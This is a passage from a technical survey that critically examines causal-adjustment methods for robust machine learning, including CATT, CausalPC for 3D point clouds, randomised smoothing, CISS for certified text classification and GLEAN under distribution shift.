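| Other cameras and streets | 57.8 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| Clear to foggy streets | 57.7 | 60.5 | 61.6 |
| Sunny days to rain, fog and night | 48.6 | 48.2 | 50.8 |
| Drone images, clear to fog and dark | 47.1 | 46.8 | 48.4 |
| Photographs to drawings and paintings | 72.7 | 71.6 | 73.3 |

Bridge helps in all five settings. The attention version, which is the closest to CATT, helps in two and does slightly worse than no adjustment in the other three. These results are only weak evidence that CATT's gains would not carry over to new conditions, because the attention version is not CATT and Hong and colleagues had an interest in beating it.

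In the ablation of Bridge on foggy streets, the projection alone raises the score from 57.7 to 60.9. Adding the learned queries, which are meant to gather information across samples, raises it to 61.6. With two other pretrained networks, the queries add 0.7 and 0.5 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from discarding weak directions in the features, which does not require a causal graph. The paper's experiments cover fog, darkness and changes of artistic style, which are not chosen to fool a particular network, and do not include an attack.

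### Does a learned feature meet the conditions?

The main objection to all three models is that nothing guarantees that a feature inside a network meets the front-door conditions. One can use biology to argue about whether tar meets them, but an attention feature is whatever training produces, and the confounder may still affect it even if the model's designers call it a mediator.

The formula's output does not show when a condition has failed. Suppose that in the smoking example the gene also affects how much tar builds up, making the probability of tar 0.2 + 0.4X + 0.2U. We now observe cancer in 77% of smokers and 23% of non-smokers, almost as before, and the front-door formula again returns 62% and 38%. The true figures are 58% and 42%, so the formula overstates the effect of smoking by more than half.

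CATT's own causal account includes such an arrow. Yang and colleagues take the confounder to be common sense, such as "a person can ride a horse", and draw arrows from it to both the image and the set of objects that the detector can find. The attention layer then selects from the features of those objects, so the confounder can affect the mediator without going through the image. Their main graph does not show this because it shortens the path to a single link between X and Y. Letting X mean the detected features instead of the pixels would avoid the problem, but it would also leave no confounding to remove, because the only back-door path in their graph runs through the detected objects, which would then be part of X.

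A year earlier, three of the same researchers had rejected attention over image regions as a mediator. In *Deconfounded Image Captioning*, Yang, Zhang and Cai (2020) called it "not a good candidate" because it covers only the concepts present in one image. They also observed that a mediator learned from the pretraining data is itself confounded by those data. They instead took the mediator from ConceptNet, an external database of everyday facts such as "apple is red". They conceded that the keywords used to search it introduced a confounder from language, but these keywords were known, so back-door adjustment could deal with them. This method raised the CIDEr-D score of BUTD by 3.1 points. CATT, with the kind of mediator they had rejected, raised it by 3.0, so one cannot tell from captioning scores whether a mediator is good.

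A fair answer to the worry about pretraining data is that a trained network has the same weights for every image, and something that never varies cannot make the features Z and the answer Y vary together. But fixed weights also mean that the input X determines Z completely, which breaks the condition that every value of Z occurs with every value of X. The formula depends on how often an answer is right when the features come from one image and the input is another. No dataset contains such a case, so the network can only extrapolate.

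The causal label is also loose because nearly the same operation can be read as a different kind of adjustment. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes attention over a set of learned vectors, much like CATT's dictionary, as *back-door* adjustment. Its vectors represent states of the confounder, while CATT's represent other inputs, and the two readings rest on different assumptions about the world. With synthetic images that have a known confounder, researchers could compare a network's output directly with the true effect, as in the smoking example, but Yang and colleagues did not try this with CATT.

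## CausalPC: front-door adjustment against attacks on 3D point clouds

CausalPC is a front-door defence for classifiers of 3D point clouds rather than images. A point cloud is a set of points in space, each with three coordinates, such as the laser scanner on a self-driving car might record. *CausalPC* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, CVPR 2024) reports that the method raised one classifier's average accuracy under four attacks from 29.2% to 72.0%. The attacks were not adapted to the defence, so its true robustness could be much lower. A search found no front-door defence for ordinary image classifiers that had been tested against adversarial perturbations.

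### Object, noise and structure

The causal graph has five variables:

$$O \to X \leftarrow U,\qquad X \to Z \to Y \leftarrow U$$

The physical object O and the hidden noise U, which includes scanner errors and the attacker's perturbation, produce the point cloud X. The structure Z, meaning the object's main parts and their arrangement, comes from X. Z and U together produce the label Y. Huang and colleagues observe that a person still recognises a table when some of its points are out of place, because people attend to Z. A network trained on correlations also learns the association that U creates between X and Y through the path X ← U → Y.

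That path exists only if the noise in the cloud also affects the label. Huang and colleagues justify the arrow U → Y by pointing to annotation errors and human bias. They use U for both these and the noise in the cloud "for convenience", but a scanner's error and an annotator's mistake are different variables. If they are independent, there is no confounding and P(Y|do(X)) equals P(Y|X). In the two datasets used for the results, people labelled computer-drawn shapes and the points were randomly sampled from those shapes afterwards, so the sampling noise cannot have influenced the labels. An attacker's perturbation can depend on the label, but then the arrow runs from the label to the perturbation, as in CausalAdv's graph.

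### Averaging over clouds of the same object

The textbook front-door formula averages over every input x′ in the population, whereas CausalPC's theorem averages only over clouds of the object o that produced x:

$$P(Y|do(X=x)) = \int P(Z|x)\left[\int P(Y|Z,X')\,P(X'|o)\,dX'\right]dZ$$

This change is sensible in practice. The textbook version would combine the structure of a table with point clouds of aeroplanes and lamps, and no classifier has been trained to label the result. Clouds of the same table differ only in their noise, which the formula is supposed to average out.

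However, the proof in the supplement to *CausalPC* (2024) mistakenly assumes that P(U|X,O) = P(U|X), meaning that once the cloud is known, the object gives no further information about the noise. This is generally false because the cloud is a collider of the object and the noise in the graph.

Suppose the object and the noise are two fair coins, each 0 or 1, and the cloud shows only their sum. A correct average gives noise 0 and noise 1 a weight of ½ each. If the object is 0, half its clouds show 0 and half show 1. A cloud showing 0 must have noise 0, and a cloud showing 1 has noise 1 with probability ½ if we don't know the object. The theorem therefore gives noise 1 a weight of ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = ¼. For object 1 the weight is ¾.

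Replacing P(Y|Z,X′) with P(Y|Z,X′,o) would correct the theorem, but CausalPC's classifier is not given the object o. The error also disappears if the exact object can be identified from every cloud. With 2,048 points per cloud this may be roughly true, so the faulty step could matter less in practice than how the modules estimate each term.

### The three modules

Before running any of its modules, CausalPC applies statistical outlier removal (SOR), an existing filter that deletes points unusually far from their nearest neighbours.

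CausalPC draws the structure z from P(Z|x) by farthest-point sampling. It picks a random point of the cloud, then repeatedly adds a point far from those already chosen, until it has 512. The idea comes from mesh models, which describe a solid by flat facets joined at vertices, and the chosen points are meant to approximate those vertices. The procedure favours isolated points, including any that an attacker has pushed away from the surface, so it depends on the filter to remove the attacker's points first.

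The original object is unavailable at test time, so CausalPC estimates it from the observed cloud. PU-Net, a network that makes sparse clouds denser, expands 2,048 points to 4,096. CausalPC then randomly selects 2,048 of these points and adds uniform noise to imitate a new scan of the same object. The supplement gives the noise range as −1 to 1, but the clouds fit inside a sphere of radius 1, so noise of that size would destroy the shape. The code presumably scales it down.

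An existing point-cloud classifier estimates P(Y|Z,X′), the probability of the label given z and x′. It computes features for z, x′ and the two sets of points joined together. The joint features are the query in two attention layers, one over the points of z and one over those of x′. A linear layer combines the results and passes them to the classifier's usual final layers. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned only the attention and final layers, for ten epochs on clean data.

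CausalPC draws ten structures and ten clouds and averages the predictions over all 100 pairs, a Monte Carlo estimate of the two integrals:

$$P(Y|do(X=x)) \approx \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} P(Y|z_i,x'_j)$$

The supplement shows 16 of these pairs for a chair that an attack had altered to make the classifier label it a plant. Ten pairs give "chair" and six give "plant". The mean probabilities are about 62% for "chair" and 36% for "plant", so averaging gives the correct label. One of the four reconstructed clouds gives "plant" whichever structure it is paired with.

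That example also shows a limit of the reconstruction. All ten clouds come from the attacked cloud x, so they keep any part of the perturbation that survives the filter and PU-Net. P(X|o) instead requires fresh scans with independent noise.

### Accuracy under ten attacks

Huang and colleagues tested three classifiers, PointNet, DGCNN and PointCNN, on ModelNet40 and ShapeNet. ModelNet40 has 40 object classes and 2,468 test clouds. ShapeNet has 55 classes, and they used 2,732 of its test clouds. Of the ten attacks, one adds points, one deletes 200 points and the other eight move points. Some of those eight also penalise changes to the surface's curvature or the spacing of its points, so that they leave few outliers for a filter to catch.

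The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over the four untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as a success. DUP-Net is SOR followed by PU-Net, and PAGN is adversarial training with perturbed features.

| Dataset and classifier | No defence | SOR | DUP-Net | Adversarial training | PAGN | CausalPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, PointNet | 40.9 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 39.8 | 54.7 | 67.4 |
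| ModelNet40, DGCNN | 29.2 | 39.2 | 38.6 | 42.4 | 39.4 | 72.0 |
| ModelNet40, PointCNN | 59.6 | 64.1 | 43.6 | 54.9 | 62.8 | 66.6 |
| ShapeNet, PointNet | 31.3 | 48.2 | 31.3 | 32.0 | 49.1 | 60.5 |
| ShapeNet, DGCNN | 27.5 | 44.3 | 35.5 | 29.7 | 39.8 | 59.9 |
| ShapeNet, PointCNN | 56.0 | 61.3 | 39.6 | 26.3 | 55.5 | 60.8 |

CausalPC's headline result, for DGCNN on ModelNet40, is the largest gain among the six results. With PointCNN, CausalPC beats SOR by 2.5 points on ModelNet40 but trails it by 0.5 points on ShapeNet.

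The averages also mix very different attacks. IFGM, which repeats normalised gradient steps, reduces an undefended DGCNN's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 0.0%, and CausalPC restores it to 75.9%. Gen3D-Pert, a version of the C&W attack, is a weak test of any defence because it leaves an undefended PointNet at 64.4%. PointNet's accuracy with CausalPC is also 64.4%. When the attacker deletes points, PointCNN does better without CausalPC (82.1%) than with it (71.7%).

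Clean accuracy on ModelNet40 rises from 86.2% to 86.9% for PointNet but falls from 88.9% to 87.3% for DGCNN and from 89.6% to 87.1% for PointCNN. On ShapeNet the drops are larger, between 3.4 and 6.2 points.

Nine attacks were tested in targeted form, where an attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a particular wrong label. On ModelNet40, CausalPC cut their average success rate from 73.1% to 2.2% for PointNet and from 67.8% to 0.7% for DGCNN. DUP-Net had already cut these rates to 7.3% and 2.0%. A low success rate is weak evidence of high accuracy, because a failed targeted attack can still produce a different wrong label. With DUP-Net protecting DGCNN, for example, targeted IFGM succeeded on only 1.1% of the clouds, but DGCNN classified only 32.1% correctly under untargeted IFGM.

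### The missing adaptive attack

Huang and colleagues discuss an adaptive attack in the supplement but did not run one, so no attack in their tables averaged gradients over the random draws. They argue that the random sampling makes the true gradient hard to estimate, and that only drastic changes to a cloud would survive the sampling. They concede that an attacker could differentiate through the whole procedure, but say that doing so for 100 classifications at a time was too demanding for their two consumer graphics cards.

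Such averaging, often called expectation over transformation, is the usual way to attack a randomised defence. To limit the computation, an attacker can draw one structure and one cloud at each step, instead of 100 pairs, and let the errors average out over a few hundred steps. Each step then takes about as much computation as an ordinary attack step plus a pass through PU-Net. A perturbation also doesn't have to be drastic to survive the random sampling. If it shifts most of the points slightly in a harmful direction, almost any random subset of them carries part of the shift.

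The parts that CausalPC shares with DUP-Net have already failed against an adaptive attack. *DUP-Net* (2018) claimed that the defence was hard to attack because SOR either keeps or deletes each point, which makes it non-differentiable. In *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) treated the filter's choice as fixed at each step and passed gradients through the remaining points. They tested this on PointNet with ModelNet40, using the same filter settings as Huang and colleagues' baselines.

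| C&W attack aimed at | Accuracy of DUP-Net |
|---|---|
| No attack | 86.3% |
| PointNet alone | 84.5% |
| PointNet and PU-Net | 74.7% |
| PointNet, PU-Net and the filter | 0.0% |

The successful attack needed perturbations about twice as large on average as those used against PointNet alone, though Sun and colleagues describe them as almost indistinguishable to a person. PGD with 200 steps did nearly as well, leaving DUP-Net at 5.4% while moving each coordinate by at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

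CausalPC adds randomness and a second set of points, so it would not necessarily fall to zero as well. But a test like Huang and colleagues' would have missed DUP-Net's weakness and could miss the same weakness in CausalPC. When their attacker added 512 points instead of 128, the success rate rose against an undefended PointNet but fell slightly against one with SOR. That drop is a warning sign, because an attacker who knew about the filter could place the extra points where they don't weaken the attack.

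The same problem affects the comparison with adversarial training. An adversarially trained network has no filter or random step to disrupt an ordinary attack, so it probably faced a harder test than CausalPC did. The baseline was also modest, fine-tuned on IFGM examples and clean clouds. Sun and colleagues got better results by changing the architecture. Point-cloud classifiers must give the same answer regardless of the points' order, and PointNet achieves this by taking the maximum of each feature over all points. Replacing the maximum with a learned operation on sorted features raised PointNet's robust accuracy on ModelNet40 by 28.5 percentage points, to 47.0%. This is below CausalPC's 67.4% with PointNet, but the attacks differ and the lower figure is more trustworthy.

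### How much the filter and resampling explain

Even against these attacks, much of the gain can be achieved without a causal formula. On ModelNet40, SOR alone provides 13.9 of the 26.5 points that CausalPC adds to PointNet, 4.5 of the 7.0 for PointCNN, and 10.0 of the 42.8 for DGCNN. Random resampling can also help by itself. In the DUP-Net experiments, deleting points at random restored accuracy to 92.0% against an attack that adds clusters of points and to 92.4% against one that adds small objects, while DUP-Net restored it to 87.6% and 68.4%.

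The filter accounts for less of the result on DGCNN than on any other network tested, and Huang and colleagues' ablation also uses DGCNN. The figures are percentage accuracies on ModelNet40.

| Variant | IFGM | Minimal | Gen3D-Pert | Drop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0 | 12.6 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 29.2 |
| Structure z only | 30.9 | 33.1 | 27.8 | 33.8 | 31.4 |
| Reconstructed cloud x′ only | 37.9 | 45.8 | 38.1 | 51.1 | 43.2 |
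| Both, without attention | 72.9 | 78.6 | 43.0 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Full CausalPC | 75.9 | 80.7 | 48.4 | 83.1 | 72.0 |

Reconstruction and resampling alone reach 43.2%, only 4.6 points above DUP-Net. The large gain comes from combining them with the structure, which is some evidence for using both in the classifier, as the formula does.

The two partial variants may simply be poor classifiers, though. Under Drop, the attack that deletes points, both do much worse than undefended DGCNN. This suggests they also struggle with clean clouds, perhaps because 512 points are too few and the reconstructions look unlike the training data. Joining the two sets gives the network a dense cloud that includes 512 of the observed points, which may just restore its ordinary accuracy. Huang and colleagues do not report clean accuracy for the variants, so we can't separate the two effects.

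The ablation also doesn't vary the number of draws. Using one structure and one cloud instead of ten of each would show what the averaging contributes. A stronger control would filter the cloud, classify 100 random subsets of it and average the predictions, with no reconstruction or separate structure. If that did about as well, ordinary averaging over altered inputs would explain the result.

### Front-door adjustment in image classifiers

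Front-door defences are rare for images, and *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021), which introduced CiiV, offers a reason. It says the formula needs an observed mediator, which is impractical when the perturbation is imperceptible. Front-door methods do exist in neighbouring areas. *Causality Based Front-Door Defense Against Backdoor Attack on Language Models* protects language models against poisoned training data. *CausalMixNet* (2025) applies front-door adjustment to medical image diagnosis and claims robustness to noise and bias, but not to attacks.

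For ordinary photographs, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning*, kept the textbook average over all training images. They avoided feeding the network z and x′ together, as CausalPC does, because it could learn to ignore x′. Instead, they define the influence of x′ as the change it makes to the network's weights in one training step. If f is the part of the network after the features h(x), θ its weights and α the step size, their approximation is

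$$P(Y|do(X=x)) \approx f_{\theta-\alpha \bar g}\big(h(x)\big)$$

where ḡ is the average gradient of the loss over the training set. To save time, they group the images of each class into clusters and estimate ḡ from a sample that represents each cluster in proportion to its size. The average is therefore the same for every input, which CATT and CausalPC do not achieve. However, treating a gradient step as conditioning on another image is a definition, not something that follows from the causal graph. Their experiments test whether a classifier copes with new kinds of image, such as a change from photographs to drawings, and involve no attacker.

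The method most similar in form to CausalPC comes from *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition* (Mao, Xia and colleagues, 2022). It combines deep features of the image with small patches from 256 randomly chosen training images and averages the predictions. The patches are supposed to account for colour, texture and background, leaving the object's shape to the deep features. Mao and colleagues also tested the same network with a single draw instead of 256, a control that is missing for CausalPC.

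On handwritten digits whose background colours changed between training and testing, a standard classifier scored 8.3%. The new network scored 38.8% with a single draw and 51.4% with the full average. On ordinary test digits, averaging lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 82.9%. One would expect this kind of loss from a network that really discards useful correlations, and CATT's results show no comparable loss.

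Mao and colleagues also tested their method on photographs with adversarially chosen backgrounds, where it scored 0.4 to 3.4 points higher than standard training, depending on the features. But swapping a background is a large change to an image, and their experiments do not include attacks that limit the size of the perturbation.

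## Smoothing in latent space, and how it differs from front-door adjustment

CausalPC averages 100 randomised predictions but offers no proof that an attack will fail. Randomised smoothing, which does come with a proof, adds random noise to an input many times and predicts from the average output or the majority vote. CISS (causal intervention by semantic smoothing) applies the idea to text classifiers and adds the noise to a network's internal features. The CISS paper interprets the averaging as back-door adjustment, but the proof holds without that interpretation, and the noise does not remove confounding.

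### Randomised smoothing and its certified radius

Take any classifier f and add Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f chooses most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an L2 norm below

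$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change g's prediction. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 because a standard normal variable lies below 1.28 in 90% of cases. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The guarantee comes from the worst classifier that fits these probabilities. An attack moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. With two classes, it does the most damage if f's errors all lie on the side the attacker moves towards, behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the probability of the original class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers it from 0.9 to 0.75, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 0.5, where the vote is tied. Every other classifier with the same p_A does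 at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also showed that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. The theorem assumes nothing about f's architecture, and f may be random.

A radius of 0.64 is small compared with the attacks in earlier sections. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.74. A radius of 0.64 covers such uniform changes only up to about 3/255.

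Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the usual procedure estimates it by sampling. It guesses the most probable class from 100 noisy copies of the image, then classifies another 100,000 copies to find a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is too low, the procedure abstains.

The noise also reduces accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, with a classifier that got 67% of clean images right. At a radius of 3.0, certified accuracy was 12%, and the noise required reduced clean accuracy to 44%.

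A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a classifier's prediction can be certified even when it is confidently wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that an image can also receive a certificate after it has been attacked, because the radius measures the distance from the current image to the next change of class. A user who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether the prediction is wrong or whether the image was attacked.

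### CISS: from latent noise to a guarantee about words

An attacker can often fool a text classifier by replacing words with synonyms. These replacements are discrete, and an L2 budget does not describe them. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, therefore pass the text x through an encoder s and add the noise n to the resulting feature vector. The smoothed output for label y is

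$$\mathbb{E}_{n\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f_y(s(x)+n)\big]$$

An earlier method, SAFER, smooths the text itself by replacing words with random synonyms. Zhao and colleagues object that its noise distribution links many unrelated words, and that its clean accuracy drops from 96% to 82% as it gains robustness.

Cohen and colleagues' formula now gives a radius R in feature space. To turn it into a guarantee about words, CISS needs a bound R̂ on how far any allowed set of substitutions can move s(x). It finds one by interval bound propagation (IBP). For each word, IBP starts with a range of input values that covers all the allowed replacements. It then works out the lowest and highest value that each unit in the next layer can take, and repeats this to the end of the encoder. If feature i has the value sᵢ and must stay between lᵢ and uᵢ, then

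$$\hat R = \sqrt{\sum_i \max(u_i - s_i,\; s_i - l_i)^2}$$

No combination of substitutions can change the prediction if R̂ ≤ R.

Suppose that σ = 1 and that 90% of the noisy copies of a film review are classified as "positive", so R = 1.28. If the encoder has two features, which substitutions can move by at most 0.9 and 0.6, then R̂ = 1.08, which is below R, and CISS certifies the review. A third feature that can move by at most 0.8 would raise R̂ to 1.35, above R, and CISS would abstain.

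IBP's intervals widen quickly with network depth. When Zhao and colleagues applied IBP to the whole of BERT, a large pretrained language network, the bounds were too loose to use. CISS applies IBP only to a shallow encoder and puts BERT after the noise, where the smoothing theorem holds for any network. It can therefore certify a much deeper classifier than IBP can alone.

Training minimises the usual cross-entropy on noisy features plus a penalty:

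$$L_{cls} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\hat R - R + m)\big]$$

The penalty trains the encoder to react less to synonyms and the classifier to vote more decisively, until R exceeds R̂ by the margin m. The value of σ hardly matters because the encoder can scale its features to match the noise. Certified accuracy on one dataset stayed between 90.14% and 90.47% over an eightfold range of σ.

### CISS's certified and measured accuracy

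Zhao and colleagues tested CISS on classifying Yelp and IMDB reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could replace any number of words with synonyms from a fixed list. The table shows the percentage certified accuracy against every such attack, and the percentage accuracy under ASCC, an attack that searches over mixtures of synonyms and then converts the result into words.

| Method | Yelp certified | Yelp under ASCC | IMDB certified | IMDB under ASCC |
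|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, undefended | none | 50.09 | none | 5.68 |
| IBP on a small network | 83.81 | 84.45 | 68.60 | 74.80 |
| SAFER | 80.63 | 80.63 | 69.20 | 69.20 |
| CISS | 90.58 | 91.72 | 76.45 | 78.29 |

CISS has the best certified accuracy on both datasets, by about seven points. The certificate also limits how much a better attack could lower the score, which remained unknown for CausalAdv and CausalPC. Against this synonym table, CISS's true robust accuracy on Yelp lies between 90.58% and 91.72%, apart from a small allowance for sampling error, so a better attack could lower the measured score by about one point. SAFER's results under attack are identical to its certified results, which would mean that ASCC succeeded on every review without a certificate. Zhao and colleagues may instead have copied the certified figures without running the attack.

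CISS was also tested on reviews that had been rewritten before the word substitutions were applied. One test changed the sentence structure, and the other added, deleted and replaced words at random. Neither kind of rewriting was used in training. CISS kept 80.7% and 83.1% accuracy on Yelp and just over 74% in both tests on IMDB, about seven points ahead of the next-best method. The certificate does not cover the rewriting, so these results depend on how good the two rewriting procedures are.

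Even for single words, the guarantee covers only the replacements in the table. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (2021) calls it unrealistic to assume that a defender knows how the attacker generates synonyms. It proposes hiding random words instead, which certifies over half of the news articles in one dataset against any change to five words. Neither guarantee implies the other, because CISS covers unlimited substitutions from a known list, while random hiding covers a few arbitrary ones.

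Certifying the 25,000 IMDB test reviews took about 12 hours on one data-centre graphics card, or 1.7 seconds per review, with 30,000 noise samples for each. Using 300 samples and lowering the confidence from 99.9% to 95% reduced certified accuracy by only 1.2 points.

### Is the injected noise a confounder?

In Zhao and colleagues' causal account, the text X determines its content C, which determines the label Y. A set of style variables N affects both the text and the label. Their example is a professional film critic, who uses more jargon than other reviewers and also gives harsher ratings. A classifier can learn that jargon means a bad review, and an attacker can then add jargon to a good one. Adjusting for N gives

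$$p(y|do(x)) = \int p(y|x,n)\,p(n)\,dn$$

They then let f(x + n) stand for p(y|x,n) and assume that p(n) is Gaussian, which turns the integral into a smoothed classifier. They conclude that randomised smoothing in general computes a causal effect, and the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) repeats this conclusion.

The two integrals have the same form, but n means something different in each. In the back-door formula, n is a fact about the review that influenced both its wording and its rating. Estimating p(y|x,n) would require data on how much jargon each reviewer uses. In smoothing, the defender generates n at random after the review and its rating exist. This n affected neither of them, so it isn't a confounder, and it gives no information about the rating beyond what the text gives. The term p(y|x,n) therefore equals p(y|x), and the integral reduces to the confounded p(y|x) it was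 meant to correct. A real smoothed classifier receives only the noisy features, so it computes a blurred version of p(y|x).

The training penalty makes the noise large enough to cover every allowed substitution, so there the noise can fairly be described as imitating what an attacker does to the style. But blurring suppresses a signal because small changes can alter it, whether or not the signal causes the label. If a critic's jargon runs through the whole review and has no synonyms in the table, it survives the noise and remains as useful to the classifier as before.

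An experiment in *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tests the causal reading directly. It applied ordinary randomised smoothing to a classifier that had to tell 0–4 from 5–9 in red and green handwritten digits. In training, each colour usually went with one of the two groups, and in testing the pairing was reversed. The classifier scored 21.01%, compared with 72.03% on digits without colours. Guessing gives 50%, so the classifier must have relied on colour. If smoothing had computed p(y|do(x)), reversing the colours would have done little harm. Qiao and colleagues added the noise to pixels instead of features, but Zhao and colleagues make the same causal claim for both.

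Their graph also has the structure front-door adjustment requires, with a hidden variable N and a mediator C between text and label. A front-door estimate would average over other real reviews, whose style varies with their ratings, whereas CISS replaces those reviews with a Gaussian distribution.

None of this weakens the certificate. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, had already moved smoothing into latent space for images, without any causal model. They did this for speed, since only the layers after the noise have to run thousands of times. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took about 8 seconds instead of 12, with a 5.93% loss in performance at σ = 0.25. They proved that if the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, meaning it stretches distances by at most a factor of L, then a latent radius of R_z guarantees a radius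 of R_z/L in the image.

### GLEAN: a certified defence under distribution shift

Qiao and colleagues use this guarantee in GLEAN, their defence for images whose spurious correlations differ between training and use. Their causal graph divides an image into content C and style S, as CausalAdv's does, but adds the domain, which is the source of the images. The relation between style and the label Y varies with the domain, while P(Y|C) stays the same across domains. Unlike CISS, GLEAN has a component that targets spurious correlations.

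That component is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which needs training images from at least two domains. If Ψ is the encoder, β the classifier that follows it and R^d their average loss in domain d, the training loss is

$$\sum_d \Big[R^d(\beta\circ\Psi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^d\big(w(\beta\circ\Psi)\big)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The number w multiplies the classifier's outputs, so the gradient shows whether the classifier would do better in that domain if it were more or less confident. Suppose colour matches the label in 90% of images in one domain and 80% in another. A classifier based on colour should be more confident in the first domain, so no single level of confidence is best for both. For a classifier based on shape, the same level can be best in both domains, so the penalty favours shape.

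The encoder has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it never increases the distance between two images. GLEAN achieves this with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths, and an activation function that only sorts its inputs. To keep a matrix orthogonal during training, GLEAN computes it as (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A is skew-symmetric (equal to minus its own transpose). The latent radius obtained by adding noise to the features therefore applies unchanged to the image.

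Qiao and colleagues also claim a theoretical guarantee across domains. According to their theorem, two images from different domains get the same prediction and the same radius if they have the same latent vector. But this is true of any classifier whose only input is the latent vector. The theorem does not address the more important question of whether a smiling face gets a similar vector in both domains.

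The experiments used three two-class tasks, the first of which was the coloured digits (CMNIST). In CelebA, a set of portraits, the network had to recognise a smile, and the spurious signal was blond hair. In DomainNet, it had to tell animals from vehicles, and the spurious signal was whether the picture was clip art or a sketch. The spurious signal agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training. The test set reversed this correlation, so a classifier relying on the signal alone would score 10%. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent with σ = 0.12, alongside that of the best of four ordinary smoothing methods at each radius.

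| Dataset | Best baseline, radius 0 | GLEAN, radius 0 | Best baseline, radius 0.25 | GLEAN, radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | 27.2 | 64.3 | 10.5 | 53.2 |
| CelebA | 31.0 | 62.0 | 26.0 | 51.0 |
| DomainNet | 33.0 | 63.0 | 28.0 | 43.0 |

GLEAN clearly relies less on the spurious signal than the baselines do, but its accuracy is still poor for tasks with two equally common classes. On such tasks, a classifier that always gives the same answer would be right half the time under any attack. At a radius of 0.25, GLEAN is only slightly more accurate than that on two datasets and less accurate on the third.

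The comparison is no better on Qiao and colleagues' preferred measure, the average certified radius, which counts wrong answers as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a classifier that always gives the same answer can achieve an arbitrarily large average, given enough noise samples. With the usual 100,000 samples, the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ. At σ = 0.12, a constant classifier would average ½ × 3.8 × 0.12 = 0.23 on a balanced test set. GLEAN averages 0.25 on CMNIST, 0.23 on CelebA and 0.21 on DomainNet. At σ = 0.25, the constant classifier would average 0.48, and GLEAN averages between 0.27 and 0.41.

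The ablations suggest that the gain over the baselines comes from IRM. Removing its penalty lowers GLEAN's results on all three datasets. Removing the Lipschitz constraint makes only a small difference on CMNIST and improves the results on DomainNet, but the image then has no valid certificate. None of the four baselines uses invariance training, so a fairer comparison would apply ordinary smoothing to the input of a network trained with IRM. Qiao and colleagues may also have certified only 100 images each from CelebA and DomainNet, since those results are all whole percentages. The standard error would then be about five points.

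GLEAN may not need noise for its certificate. Its classifier β is a single linear layer, and Cohen and colleagues showed that smoothing leaves a linear two-class classifier unchanged. The certified radius is then the distance from the feature vector to the decision boundary, which a formula gives exactly in one pass. Sampling 100,000 times only estimates the same distance, and the estimate is capped at 3.8σ. Brau and colleagues describe this single-pass certificate as the main attraction of networks with a known Lipschitz constant. Noise during training might still help by pushing feature vectors away from the boundary.

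CISS and GLEAN both rest on the assumption that a meaningful latent space is a good place to add noise. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compared an ordinary image network with a concept bottleneck, which first predicts named attributes and then derives the class from them. When noise was added in latent space, the ordinary network generally had higher accuracy and larger latent radii than the bottleneck on photographs of birds, so features that people can name are not necessarily more stable.

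### An adjusted predictor can still be attacked

In the smoking example, front-door adjustment gives a cancer probability of 0.62 for smokers and 0.38 for non-smokers, in place of the confounded 0.78 and 0.22. Suppose a predictor uses the adjusted figures and outputs "cancer" when the probability is above 0.5. An attacker who changes a record from "smoker" to "non-smoker" lowers the probability from 0.62 to 0.38 and changes the prediction. An attacker who controls the mediator can lower it further, from 0.70 to 0.30, by changing "tar" to "no tar". Adjustment removes the confounding, but the predictor still responds to smoking and tar because both affect cancer.

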